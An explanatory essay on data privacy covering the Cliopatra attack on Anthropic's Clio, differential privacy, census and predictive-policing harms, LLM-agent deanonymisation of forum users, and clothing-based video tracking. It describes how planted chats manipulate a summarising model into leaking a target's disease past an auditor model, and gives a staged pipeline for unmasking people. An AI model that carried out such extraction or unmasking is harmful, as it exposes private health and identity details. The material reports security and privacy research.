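The auditor failed for the same reason. In a later test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack extracted a disease with confidence from 163 descriptions across the four model families. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score, often stating that they contained no names or places. It received only the text of the description, so it could not detect that 49 of the 50 chats were fake.

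The researchers also wrote a version that disguises the result as a harmless request, in case people inspect the descriptions. With Claude, it worked almost as often as the undisguised version. Another variant recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 chats about programming. Users in those chats had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the theft easier.

### Larger samples and real patients

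The attack becomes much less effective as the number of chats grows. With Claude and five known symptoms, it produced a confident answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 chats, so the largest collection had about 2,000 clusters, compared with 20 in the smallest. With more clusters, a small difference in wording is more likely to separate the target from the planted chats.

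An average success rate would make the remaining risk look negligible. If the attacker guessed whenever the attack gave no answer, and half the guesses were right, the attacker would be right about 63% of the time with 1,000 chats and 51% with 100,000, compared with 50% from guessing alone. But for two targets in the largest collection, the attacker would not have to guess, so a restriction that has to protect the most exposed person still fails. How often it would fail is uncertain, because two successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

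Clio can draw on millions of conversations, but a single study may use far fewer. Anthropic's recent studies with outside researchers used about 250,000 each, not much more than the largest test. But these were random samples from much heavier traffic, and sampling makes the attack harder in two ways. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 100, Maria's chat would have a 1% chance of being in the data, and the attacker would have to plant about 5,000 chats to get 50 of them in. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, the chance of exposing her would be about 1 in 5,000. It would probably be even lower, because the attacker could not control how many planted chats got in. If too many did, the model writing the description might read a sample that left hers out.

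The attacker would also need more accounts than the experiment required, because the copy of Clio counted only chats towards the minimum, whereas Anthropic's version also counts accounts. Running many accounts is feasible but risky, since Anthropic has used Clio to find and ban a network of automated spam accounts.

The invented patients also made the attack easier because each target chat stated an age, a gender, symptoms and a disease in a few sentences, as the researchers had asked Claude to do. Some real chats in WildChat look like this. A real attacker would also have to know or guess that Maria had asked Claude about her health during the period under study. The success rates therefore apply to people who have written a suitable chat. They may be a small share of users, but the study leaves that share unknown because Annamalai and colleagues, for good ethical reasons, did not attack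 real patients.

### Why a passive test found no leaks

A test published in January 2026 seems to show that simple precautions are enough to prevent leaks. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 conversations and planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in many of them. A program then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 leaked at least one. Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything in the descriptions that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. Measured leakage fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

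Mehta measured accidental leaks, whereas Annamalai and colleagues measured what someone could extract on purpose. The redaction program in Mehta's test searched for strings with a known format. Names of diseases have no such format, and a useful description of health conversations has to be able to mention them. A minimum of 25 conversations also helps only if the other 24 come from people unconnected with the attacker. That was true in Mehta's test because nobody was attacking, but an attacker can make it false. Mehta also did not test redaction and the minimum separately, so the results don't show how much the minimum helped, even against accidental leaks.

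### Anthropic's response

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. In August 2026, however, it widened access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had designed their own studies. The groups received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic also released to the public.

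Before the release, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters. They identified none, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This was another passive test, because the specialists worked from finished clusters and could not insert chats of their own.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) discusses planted chats without naming Cliopatra. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes a study's period only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question the models would be answering. The planted chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, and staff review every cluster before release.

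Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. In their view, privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough chats, perhaps millions. Anthropic's argument is stronger for an ordinary attacker, such as an insurer curious about one customer. But the obstacles it relies on come from how it runs the studies, and they will weaken if many more researchers take part. Human reviewers may also fail to catch descriptions designed to look harmless, though Annamalai and colleagues did not test theirs on human reviewers. The two sides agree about the harm, since Anthropic's own list of privacy violations includes inferring that an identifiable person has a serious medical condition.

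Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. The open-source project prompted these changes, but they would also make Cliopatra harder to carry out. With a minimum of 1,000 users, an attacker would need 999 accounts, though the attack would otherwise work the same way.

When a study sorts conversations into fixed categories, readers can also work out a withheld result by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the one that Clio withheld must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this inference as a violation only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

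### Adding noise before a model writes the summary

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a similar system at Google, *Urania*, that satisfies differential privacy. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers behind Cliopatra, also co-wrote *Urania*, and Google competes with Anthropic, so the comparison between the two systems is not independent, though both papers describe their methods in detail.

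Urania also first summarises each conversation and converts the summary into numbers. It then adds noise at three points. The clustering algorithm produces slightly random cluster centres, and the program assigns each conversation to the nearest one. The program then adds noise to each cluster's size before checking whether the cluster is large enough. Finally, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the program adds noise to the keyword counts. A second model writes the description from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations.

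This design removes the route that Cliopatra uses. Only keywords from the list reach the model that writes the description, so an attacker's instructions cannot reach it. Each conversation can add at most five keywords, and the noise is large enough to partly hide that contribution. The guarantee holds even if the models ignore their instructions, because it depends only on the noise and the per-conversation limit.

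Urania loses a lot of information in exchange for privacy. Liu and colleagues tested it on public chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those found by a simplified Clio without noise. At their weakest privacy setting (a total ε of about 17), Urania captured 72% of the topics. At the strongest (an ε of about 5), it captured 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even an ε of 5 guarantees only weak privacy. A provider with far more conversations could use a smaller ε for common topics, but rare topics would still tend to disappear.

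The descriptions also became vaguer. For a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the system without noise gave the topic as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the comparison is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are useful.

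Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a simplified version of Urania that had the possible diseases in its keyword list and kept small clusters. Against Clio, every confident answer in this comparison was right. Against Urania at an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% were right, depending on the model family, because the noise often put an unrelated disease in the description. At an ε of 50, between 58% and 100% were right. Even an ε of 25 guarantees almost nothing, as the previous section explained. The researchers did not test the smaller values that would give a stronger guarantee but make the summaries miss most topics.

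The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so it is weaker for someone who discusses the same illness in several conversations. Google's researchers overlook such limits in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), which presents Urania as a way to analyse users' prompts. They write that even if the keywords contain personal data, "the generated summaries are not going to contain this data". Differential privacy does not guarantee this, and at an ε of 50 the attack still recovered diseases.

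*SHIP* (2026) presents a later method of summarising text with differential privacy and compares it with five others, including Urania. OpenAI has taken a simpler approach, which Annamalai and colleagues describe but do not attack. Its classifiers label each chat from fixed lists, and it publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. An attacker could still plant chats to reach that number, but no model writes a sentence that could reveal an unexpected detail. The fixed lists also prevent OpenAI from discovering uses that nobody thought to list, and finding such uses was one of Anthropic's main reasons for building Clio.

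## Harm done with group-level predictions alone

A hospital can keep outsiders from recovering any patient's score if it adds enough noise to its averages and stops answering when the privacy budget runs out. But people can still use the averages against patients, including those the hospital has never treated. Suppose the hospital reports that people over 60 who have had lung cancer and develop a new cough have a 30% chance of dying within thirty days. An insurer that knows these three facts about Maria can refuse to cover her, even if her record wasn't used to calculate the figure.

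### Why useful statistics reveal something about everyone

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this standard in general. In their example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who hears that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little from that alone, but can work out her height after looking up the average, even if Gross is not in the database.

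The proof generalizes this example. A helper knows a secret about someone, written as a string of bits y, and the answers that the database will give. From those answers the helper extracts a random-looking string r of the same length, then computes z = y ⊕ r, which has a 1 wherever y and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. To anyone without access to the database, z looks like random noise, but an attacker with access can compute r from the answers and recover y. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this as long as they stay useful, because some extraction methods produce the same r from any two sets of answers that are nearly alike.

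Dwork and Naor call this attacker "arguably contrived", since the helper must already know the secret. The insurer needs only a general pattern and a few facts about Maria, so its inference is a much greater practical concern.

Under differential privacy, the insurer's inference is not a breach, because the insurer would have seen almost the same 30% figure if Maria's record had been missing. She could not have protected herself by withholding it. A definition strict enough to rule out this inference would also stop researchers from reporting that lung cancer shortens lives.

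The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups. If one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, c records together can change it by a factor of up to e^(cε). With ε at 0.1, the limit is about 11% for one person but a factor of 22,000 for a hundred neighbours. Dwork and Naor expected this, since the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. Such groups include the residents of a neighbourhood and the members of an ethnic minority.

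### Census tables in 1942 and after 2001

The US government used group figures to plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast during the Second World War. LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* quotes the historian Margo Anderson, who found with William Seltzer that within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau began compiling reports on where Japanese Americans lived. In February 1942 President Roosevelt signed the order that led to the removal, and the bureau sent a senior official to the army headquarters in San Francisco that planned the operation. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* quotes the War Department's report, which called the 1940 census the "most important single source of information prior to the evacuation". The government held about 120,000 people in camps.

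Population tables were useful to the army because it was removing everyone of Japanese ancestry from whole areas. To plan transport and camps, it needed to know how many of them lived in each place, but not their names. Differential privacy would have offered little protection, because noise large enough to hide one person would barely change a count of a thousand.

In 2000 the bureau apologised for sharing these figures. Two years later it gave US security officials a table of cities with more than 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry, and in December 2003 it supplied a second table with counts by ZIP code. The privacy organisation EPIC obtained the documents in July 2004. According to its *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*, the second table was more than a thousand pages long and counted Egyptians, Iraqis, Palestinians and other groups separately. In one of the documents, a customs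 official explained that the figures would help customs choose languages for airport signs about declaring currency.

In *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, El-Badry and Swanson (2007) doubted this explanation because the tables covered cities without airports and 98% of Arab Americans spoke fluent English. But they accepted that the bureau had broken no law, and that anyone who knew how to use its public website could have produced the same tables. EPIC reported no case of officials using the tables to find or question anyone, although the agencies had blacked out much of the material. El-Badry and Swanson were more concerned that people would stop trusting the bureau and answering its surveys.

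The bureau then said it would no longer help law enforcement and intelligence agencies with tables on ethnic groups and other sensitive populations. This restricted the help those agencies could get, but it did little to limit what they could learn as long as the website offered the same figures.

### Predicting crime by place

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen rather than who will commit it. The best-known program, PredPol, divided a city into squares about 150 metres wide and gave officers a map of the riskiest ones for each shift. The company, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, used no data on race. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, the company said this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems. The EU's AI Act bans certain predictions about individuals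 but exempts location-based prediction.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, published the formula. The score of square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier crimes in the square. The first term, μₙ, is the square's long-term crime rate. Each new crime raises the score by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω, much as aftershocks become rarer after an earthquake. The software knows only about crimes that the police have recorded, so it predicts where they will record more.

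### How patrols can distort the next prediction

Officers record more crime where they spend more time, and the software then uses those records to decide where to send them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process as an urn of coloured balls. Imagine one officer and two districts, A and B:

1. The urn holds a ball for every crime already recorded, red for A and black for B.
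2. Each morning someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The officer patrols the matching district.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. The other district gains none, because nobody was there to look.
4. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

With nA red balls and nB black ones, and true crime rates of λA and λB, the chance that the next added ball is red is

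nA λA / (nA λA + nB λB).

The correct share for A would be λA / (λA + λB). The number of balls enters the formula because it determines how often the officer visits. If the districts have equal crime rates and A gets 90% of the visits, 90% of the new records will come from A. The urn then eventually settles at a random mixture that depends on the starting balls, and the police never learn that the districts are alike. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

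Including crimes that residents report makes the distortion much smaller. When reports and police discoveries have equal weight in the example, 53.6% of patrols go to B under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct share. The danger is therefore greatest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves. The reduction assumes, however, that residents report crime equally readily in both districts. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's actual algorithm, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

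They also proposed a remedy that leaves the software unchanged. If police visit a district on 90% of days, 90% of the crimes they discover there are discarded before the data is updated. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its predictions with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and census data, according to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary of the study. The estimates showed drug use all over the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reported that this policing would have targeted Black people at about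 twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, the algorithm favoured those places even more strongly.

PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys provide an independent check on police records, and that reports from the public can be biased too. The objection still matters, because the Oakland result shows what the algorithm does with heavily skewed records, and burglary records may be less skewed. Researchers disagree about the direction of any bias in reporting. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites official figures in which Black, Latino and poorer victims report crimes more often than others. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the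 Loop*, cites a long-term study in which non-white victims report them less often.

The Markup's earlier investigation of real predictions for 38 police departments found that the software sent officers disproportionately to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. It did not establish how much of this disparity came from biased records and how much from differences in crime.

### Tests in Plainfield and Los Angeles

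Patrols make such software hard to test, since an officer's presence may prevent the predicted crime. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought Geolitica's software but say they never used it to direct patrols, which largely removed this problem. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how reporters compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the town's crime reports, after removing the few squares that officers had visited. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime in that square during the predicted shift of roughly 11 hours.

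| Type of crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

The software anticipated 14% of robberies and assaults in Plainfield and 7% of burglaries. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the same number of squares placed at random would have caught roughly 2% of the robberies and assaults and 3% of the burglaries. The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than someone throwing darts at a map therefore seems too harsh. Plainfield had only 336 crimes of the predicted types, so nearly all of the 23,631 predictions were bound to be wrong.

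Still, for every correct prediction of robbery or assault, police would have had to watch about 180 squares for a whole shift. Each wasted patrol exposes the people in that square to extra police attention. Officers may also be able to beat random guessing without software. A police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

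Mohler and colleagues compared the algorithm with police analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. On 510 days between 2011 and 2013, they randomly gave officers either the algorithm's map or an analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. In one division, the researchers also checked each method on days when officers were using the other map. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, while random squares would have contained 1.0%.

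The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols guided by it cut crime by 7.4%, and found no significant effect for the analysts' maps. But they randomised only the maps, not how long officers spent in the squares. Officers went there when they had time, so patrols could have been longer on days with little crime even if they had no effect on it. Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, and five held stock in it.

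Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the results were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, nevertheless presents the 7.4% as a significant improvement over the analysts' patrols.

The same follow-up, published in 2018, examined arrests during the trial. Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of those arrested under both kinds of map, and total arrests did not rise in any division. But inside the marked squares, police made about twice as many arrests when they used the algorithm's map. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in those squares, since arrests per crime were similar or lower. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.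 They also compared the algorithm only with analysts, so if both sent police to the same communities unfairly, the comparison would not reveal it.

In 2023 the magazine Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own similar product, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction model.

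### What the missing names prevent

The wartime census also provides evidence that withholding names makes it harder to pursue particular people. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson released documents showing that the bureau had handed over the names and addresses of individual Japanese Americans in August 1943, more than a year after the removal began. Anderson explains in Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* that such records would have been useful for finding people who had evaded internment. Aggregate tables could not have been used to find them. But the bureau still held the names, and it released them within seven days of the request because the government had suspended the legal protection of census records in March 1942.

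To protect a whole group, a provider has to make the figures less useful for targeting it, for example by publishing counts for states instead of ZIP codes or by leaving out ancestry. The coarsening that the Commerce Department now requires for US statistics could protect a group better than noise, but it would also make the figures less useful to people who want to help that group.

Newark, New Jersey, used a related method that links crime to features of a place, and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. The police could have used the same results to plan patrols, so a rule that allows predictions about places but not people would have permitted both uses.

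## Describing a person without naming them

The details in a description of one person can often identify them even when the writer leaves out the name. This differs from a population table, which has no names because it counts people. The number of details needed to identify someone depends on how common each one is and how many people the description might fit.

### Counting the bits in a description

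Researchers use bits to measure how far a fact narrows a search. Each bit halves the number of people who might fit. A fact that is true of a fraction p of the population carries log₂(1/p) bits, and identifying one person among N takes log₂ N bits. For a city of 4 million people, that is about 22 bits, which four ordinary facts can supply.

| Fact | Share of residents who fit | Bits |
|---|---|---|
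| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Birth year | about 1 in 64 | 6 |
| Occupation | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| District | 1 in 50 | 5.6 |
| All four, if independent | 1 in 6.4 million | 22.6 |

A description that reaches 22 bits may still fit more than one person. In this city, an average of 0.6 other residents would share all four facts by chance, and the probability that nobody else does is about 54%. A fifth fact that is true of one resident in 20 adds 4.3 bits and raises that probability to 97%.

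The simple sum is also wrong when the facts are correlated, because a second fact then counts only for what it adds to the first:

bits(A and B) = log₂(1/P(A)) + log₂(1/P(B given A)).

Suppose the occupation is midwife and 99% of midwives are women. Learning that a midwife is a woman adds about 0.01 bits instead of 1, and on average 1.2 other residents will fit her description. Learning that a midwife is a man adds 6.6 bits, and the chance that anyone else fits his description is about 1 in 80. On average across a population, correlation between attributes can only lower the total number of bits. But people with unusual combinations of attributes are easier to find than the simple sum suggests, so a rule that allows a fixed number of attributes per description would protect them least.

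### Two early attacks and their corrections

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, obtained hospital records that Massachusetts had released without names, and bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. She used the list to find Governor William Weld's hospital record. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code. In 2000 Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex together would single out 87% of Americans.

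Later researchers found weaknesses in both results. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Counting bits, as for the city above, also gives a lower figure, about 65% for a ZIP code with 20,000 residents. Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out in 2012 that the voter list omitted many Cambridge adults, any of whom might have shared Weld's details. The match was convincing largely because newspapers had reported that Weld collapsed in public and went to hospital. Still, even at the corrected figure, three common facts single out most Americans.

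Film ratings are just as distinctive. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008) that an attacker could pick out a subscriber's record 99% of the time by knowing eight of their ratings, even if two were wrong, and the dates of those ratings to within two weeks. Their method gave more weight to obscure films because fewer people have rated them, so each rating carries more identifying information.

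The 99% applies to an attacker who already has the eight ratings. When Narayanan and Shmatikov looked for such ratings on the public film site IMDb, they checked about 50 users and found two likely matches, which they could not confirm. They called the comparison a proof of concept, though people often wrongly retell the attack as a mass unmasking of Netflix customers. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission.

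Both attacks needed data in neat columns. Identifying who wrote ordinary forum posts meant reading the posts, guessing facts about the writer and searching by hand, which took too long to do for more than a few people.

### Language models that do the searching

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could take over this work. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, removing names, usernames, personal web addresses and anything else that would directly identify them, but keeping employers, universities, hobbies and even the names of colleagues. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary.

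The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, named 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Its recall (the share of people it found) was 67%, and its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did less well on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. The second group mostly discussed software engineering in general terms and said little that would distinguish them from one another.

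Those users had all revealed their identities somewhere, so the researchers also tested the agent on people who had not. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after redacting some details. The agent searched for 33 of them who had described their past research, and proposed names for 11. Lermen and colleagues checked the names by hand and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them. They accepted the other nine but could not confirm them for certain. They report this as 50% more matches than the six Tianshi Li found in an earlier study, but Li had tried only 24 scientists, so the success rates are almost the same (27% and 25%). Either rate supports Park and colleagues' decision to withhold the two-hour interviews they used to build their simulated people.

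To find out what made such attacks work, Lermen and colleagues also built a system with four separate stages. It ran in the opposite direction, starting from a LinkedIn profile and searching 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same person's.

1. Extract: a model turns each person's posts into a short profile of jobs, interests and other details.
2. Search: a program converts the profiles into lists of numbers, much as Clio does with its facets, and finds the 100 accounts most similar to the target.
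3. Reason: a model reads those 100 profiles and picks the best match or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the stronger model states how confident it is, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen level. A higher level gives fewer but more reliable matches.

The researchers compared this system with an adaptation of the Netflix attack, which matched people on 332 fixed attributes such as employers, schools and programming languages.

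| Method | People found at 90% precision | People found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people it looked for and gave four or five wrong answers. Most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist. Similar profiles are easy to find, but deciding whether two of them belong to the same person requires judging which shared details are rare.

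The older method was at a disadvantage here because Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed it for film ratings, so Lermen and colleagues also tested film discussions on Reddit. They divided the posts of 9,781 users between a general film forum and several specialised ones, then matched the halves using only opinions about films. The new system found only 2.8% of users at 99% precision, while the older one found none. The results also show that users become easier to identify as bits accumulate. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

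In a third test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and let the system use everything in them. It matched about a third of the users at 99% precision, which suggests that switching to a new account gives little protection to people who keep the same interests.

### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures are probably too high for ordinary users. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and may have revealed more than a careful person would, even after the cleaning. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles their secret one. The researchers argue that false matches should be no more common in real attacks, so the matches the system reports could still be trusted.

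That argument leaves out people who have no account to find. Most of the tests guaranteed that every target had a match among the candidates. In general, if a share π of the targets has one,

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F),

where R is the share of those targets whom the system matches correctly, W the share whom it matches wrongly, and F the share of people without a match for whom it names someone anyway. As π falls, the last term comes to dominate.

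Lermen and colleagues used this formula to estimate that, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This estimate is very uncertain because the test included only 5,000 people without a match. Among 10 million targets, 1,000 would have a match and the system would find 90 of them. To reach 90% precision, it could make only 10 false matches among all the others, or about one in a million. The system must have made no false matches among the 5,000 people in the test, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 6 in 10,000, which would produce 6,000 false matches alongside the 90 correct ones.

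The search also gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but slowly. At 90% precision, recall on Hacker News fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Extrapolating this trend gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but the researchers had no data beyond 89,000. They describe a similar projection for Reddit as coarse and subject to large margins of error.

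The attack is most dangerous when the attacker has a short list of candidates and good reason to think the person is on it. An employer who wants to know which of 500 employees wrote an anonymous complaint needs only 9 bits of information, and π is close to 1 because the writer is almost certainly an employee.

AI providers could train their models to refuse to unmask people, and refusals may explain why the agent did not name some of the 22 scientists it missed. But Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals will help much, because each step looks like ordinary work. Recruiters and market researchers summarise people's posts, search for similar profiles and rank shortlists every day. Only the combination is harmful, and no single provider would have seen all of it in the Hacker News test, because the stages used models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The researchers suggest that websites limit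 bulk downloads and detect automated copying, which would make it harder to attack everyone at once but would do little to protect a person whom an attacker has already chosen.

### Following people by their clothes

Police can follow someone through a city without learning their name. Track, a program from the US company Veritone, searches video for people by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories. An investigator can also select a person in one recording, and the software will find similar-looking people in others. It then assembles a timeline of where that person went. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025), agencies can add footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube and residents' doorbells.

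Clothes work well for identifying a person without a name because the description only has to distinguish them from a small crowd. If 5,000 people pass through a station in an hour, about 12 bits of information are enough to single one out, and an unusual coat, a backpack and a hairstyle may provide that much.

In 2025 Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that the idea was "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in finding criminals. Some US states and cities restrict face recognition, but those laws often apply only to biometric data, which usually includes faces and fingerprints but not clothing.

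Veritone defends Track by saying that it does not identify anyone. Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, called it a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of long recordings, not a general surveillance tool. Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), a brochure for the product, states that it "does not perform automated identification". But on an older product page, Veritone advertised Track as "capable of uniquely identifying persons" without personally identifiable information. The older wording is more accurate, because a timeline of one person's movements identifies that person even without a name, and officers can learn the name by waiting at the place where the timeline ends. Gacek's description also fits poorly with an October 2024 press release in which Veritone suggested "near real-time surveillance during public gatherings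 or protests".

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that Track raises many of the same concerns as face recognition. Nathan Wessler, one of its lawyers, pointed out that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter looks the same day after day. Track also works on footage in which no face is visible, so police can search recordings that were previously useless to them. The comparison with face recognition is strongest over hours or days, because people change their clothes. Over longer periods, much depends on how often Track confuses two people who dress alike, and Veritone's product pages give no error rate.

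Steelberg said in 2025 that Track would work on live video within a year. Intel's July 2026 brochure still describes it as a tool for recorded video. Veritone's *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, a more recent product page, advertises insight into a person's "activities and associations", which goes well beyond finding a moment in a recording.

Flock, a larger company with a network of some 120,000 cameras and licence plate readers across the United States, has begun to offer similar searches. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported in July 2026 that police had used the network at least hundreds of times to look for people, with searches such as "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

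TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* described Wired's findings about a "watch list" that monitors part of a city until someone who fits a written description appears. Flock blocks some search terms for race, ethnicity and religion. 404 Media found searches by race, so the blocks either came later or missed some wordings. Another Flock tool does not require a description of the person. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officers can search for patterns of movement without starting from a licence plate, a name or a crime.

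### Assistants that describe photos but refuse names

Makers of general-purpose assistants have set stricter limits, at least for faces. In 2023 OpenAI gave an early version of GPT-4 with vision to Be My Eyes, an app that describes the world to blind users. Many users wanted to know what the people around them looked like, and some wanted to know who those people were. The New York Times reported in July 2023 that one blind user, Jonathan Mosen, had enjoyed descriptions of people in photos until the app began withholding information about faces for privacy reasons. This first restriction removed useful descriptions as well as names.

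OpenAI explained its approach that September in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a report on the model's risks. The company tested the model on photos of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. After training, the model refused to identify people more than 98% of the time, and its rate of correct identifications fell to 0%. These were OpenAI's own tests of direct requests, so they provide little evidence of how the model responds when users try different wordings to get past a refusal.

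Other rules depend on where the identity comes from. When OpenAI added voice to GPT-4o in 2024, it trained the model not to identify a speaker by voice but still to name the person associated with a famous quotation. In its published instructions for Claude from the same year, Anthropic told the model to respond as if it were "completely face blind". Claude could discuss a person the user named, but could not confirm that the photo showed them. In 2025 Anthropic's developer documentation still stated that Claude would refuse to name people in images.

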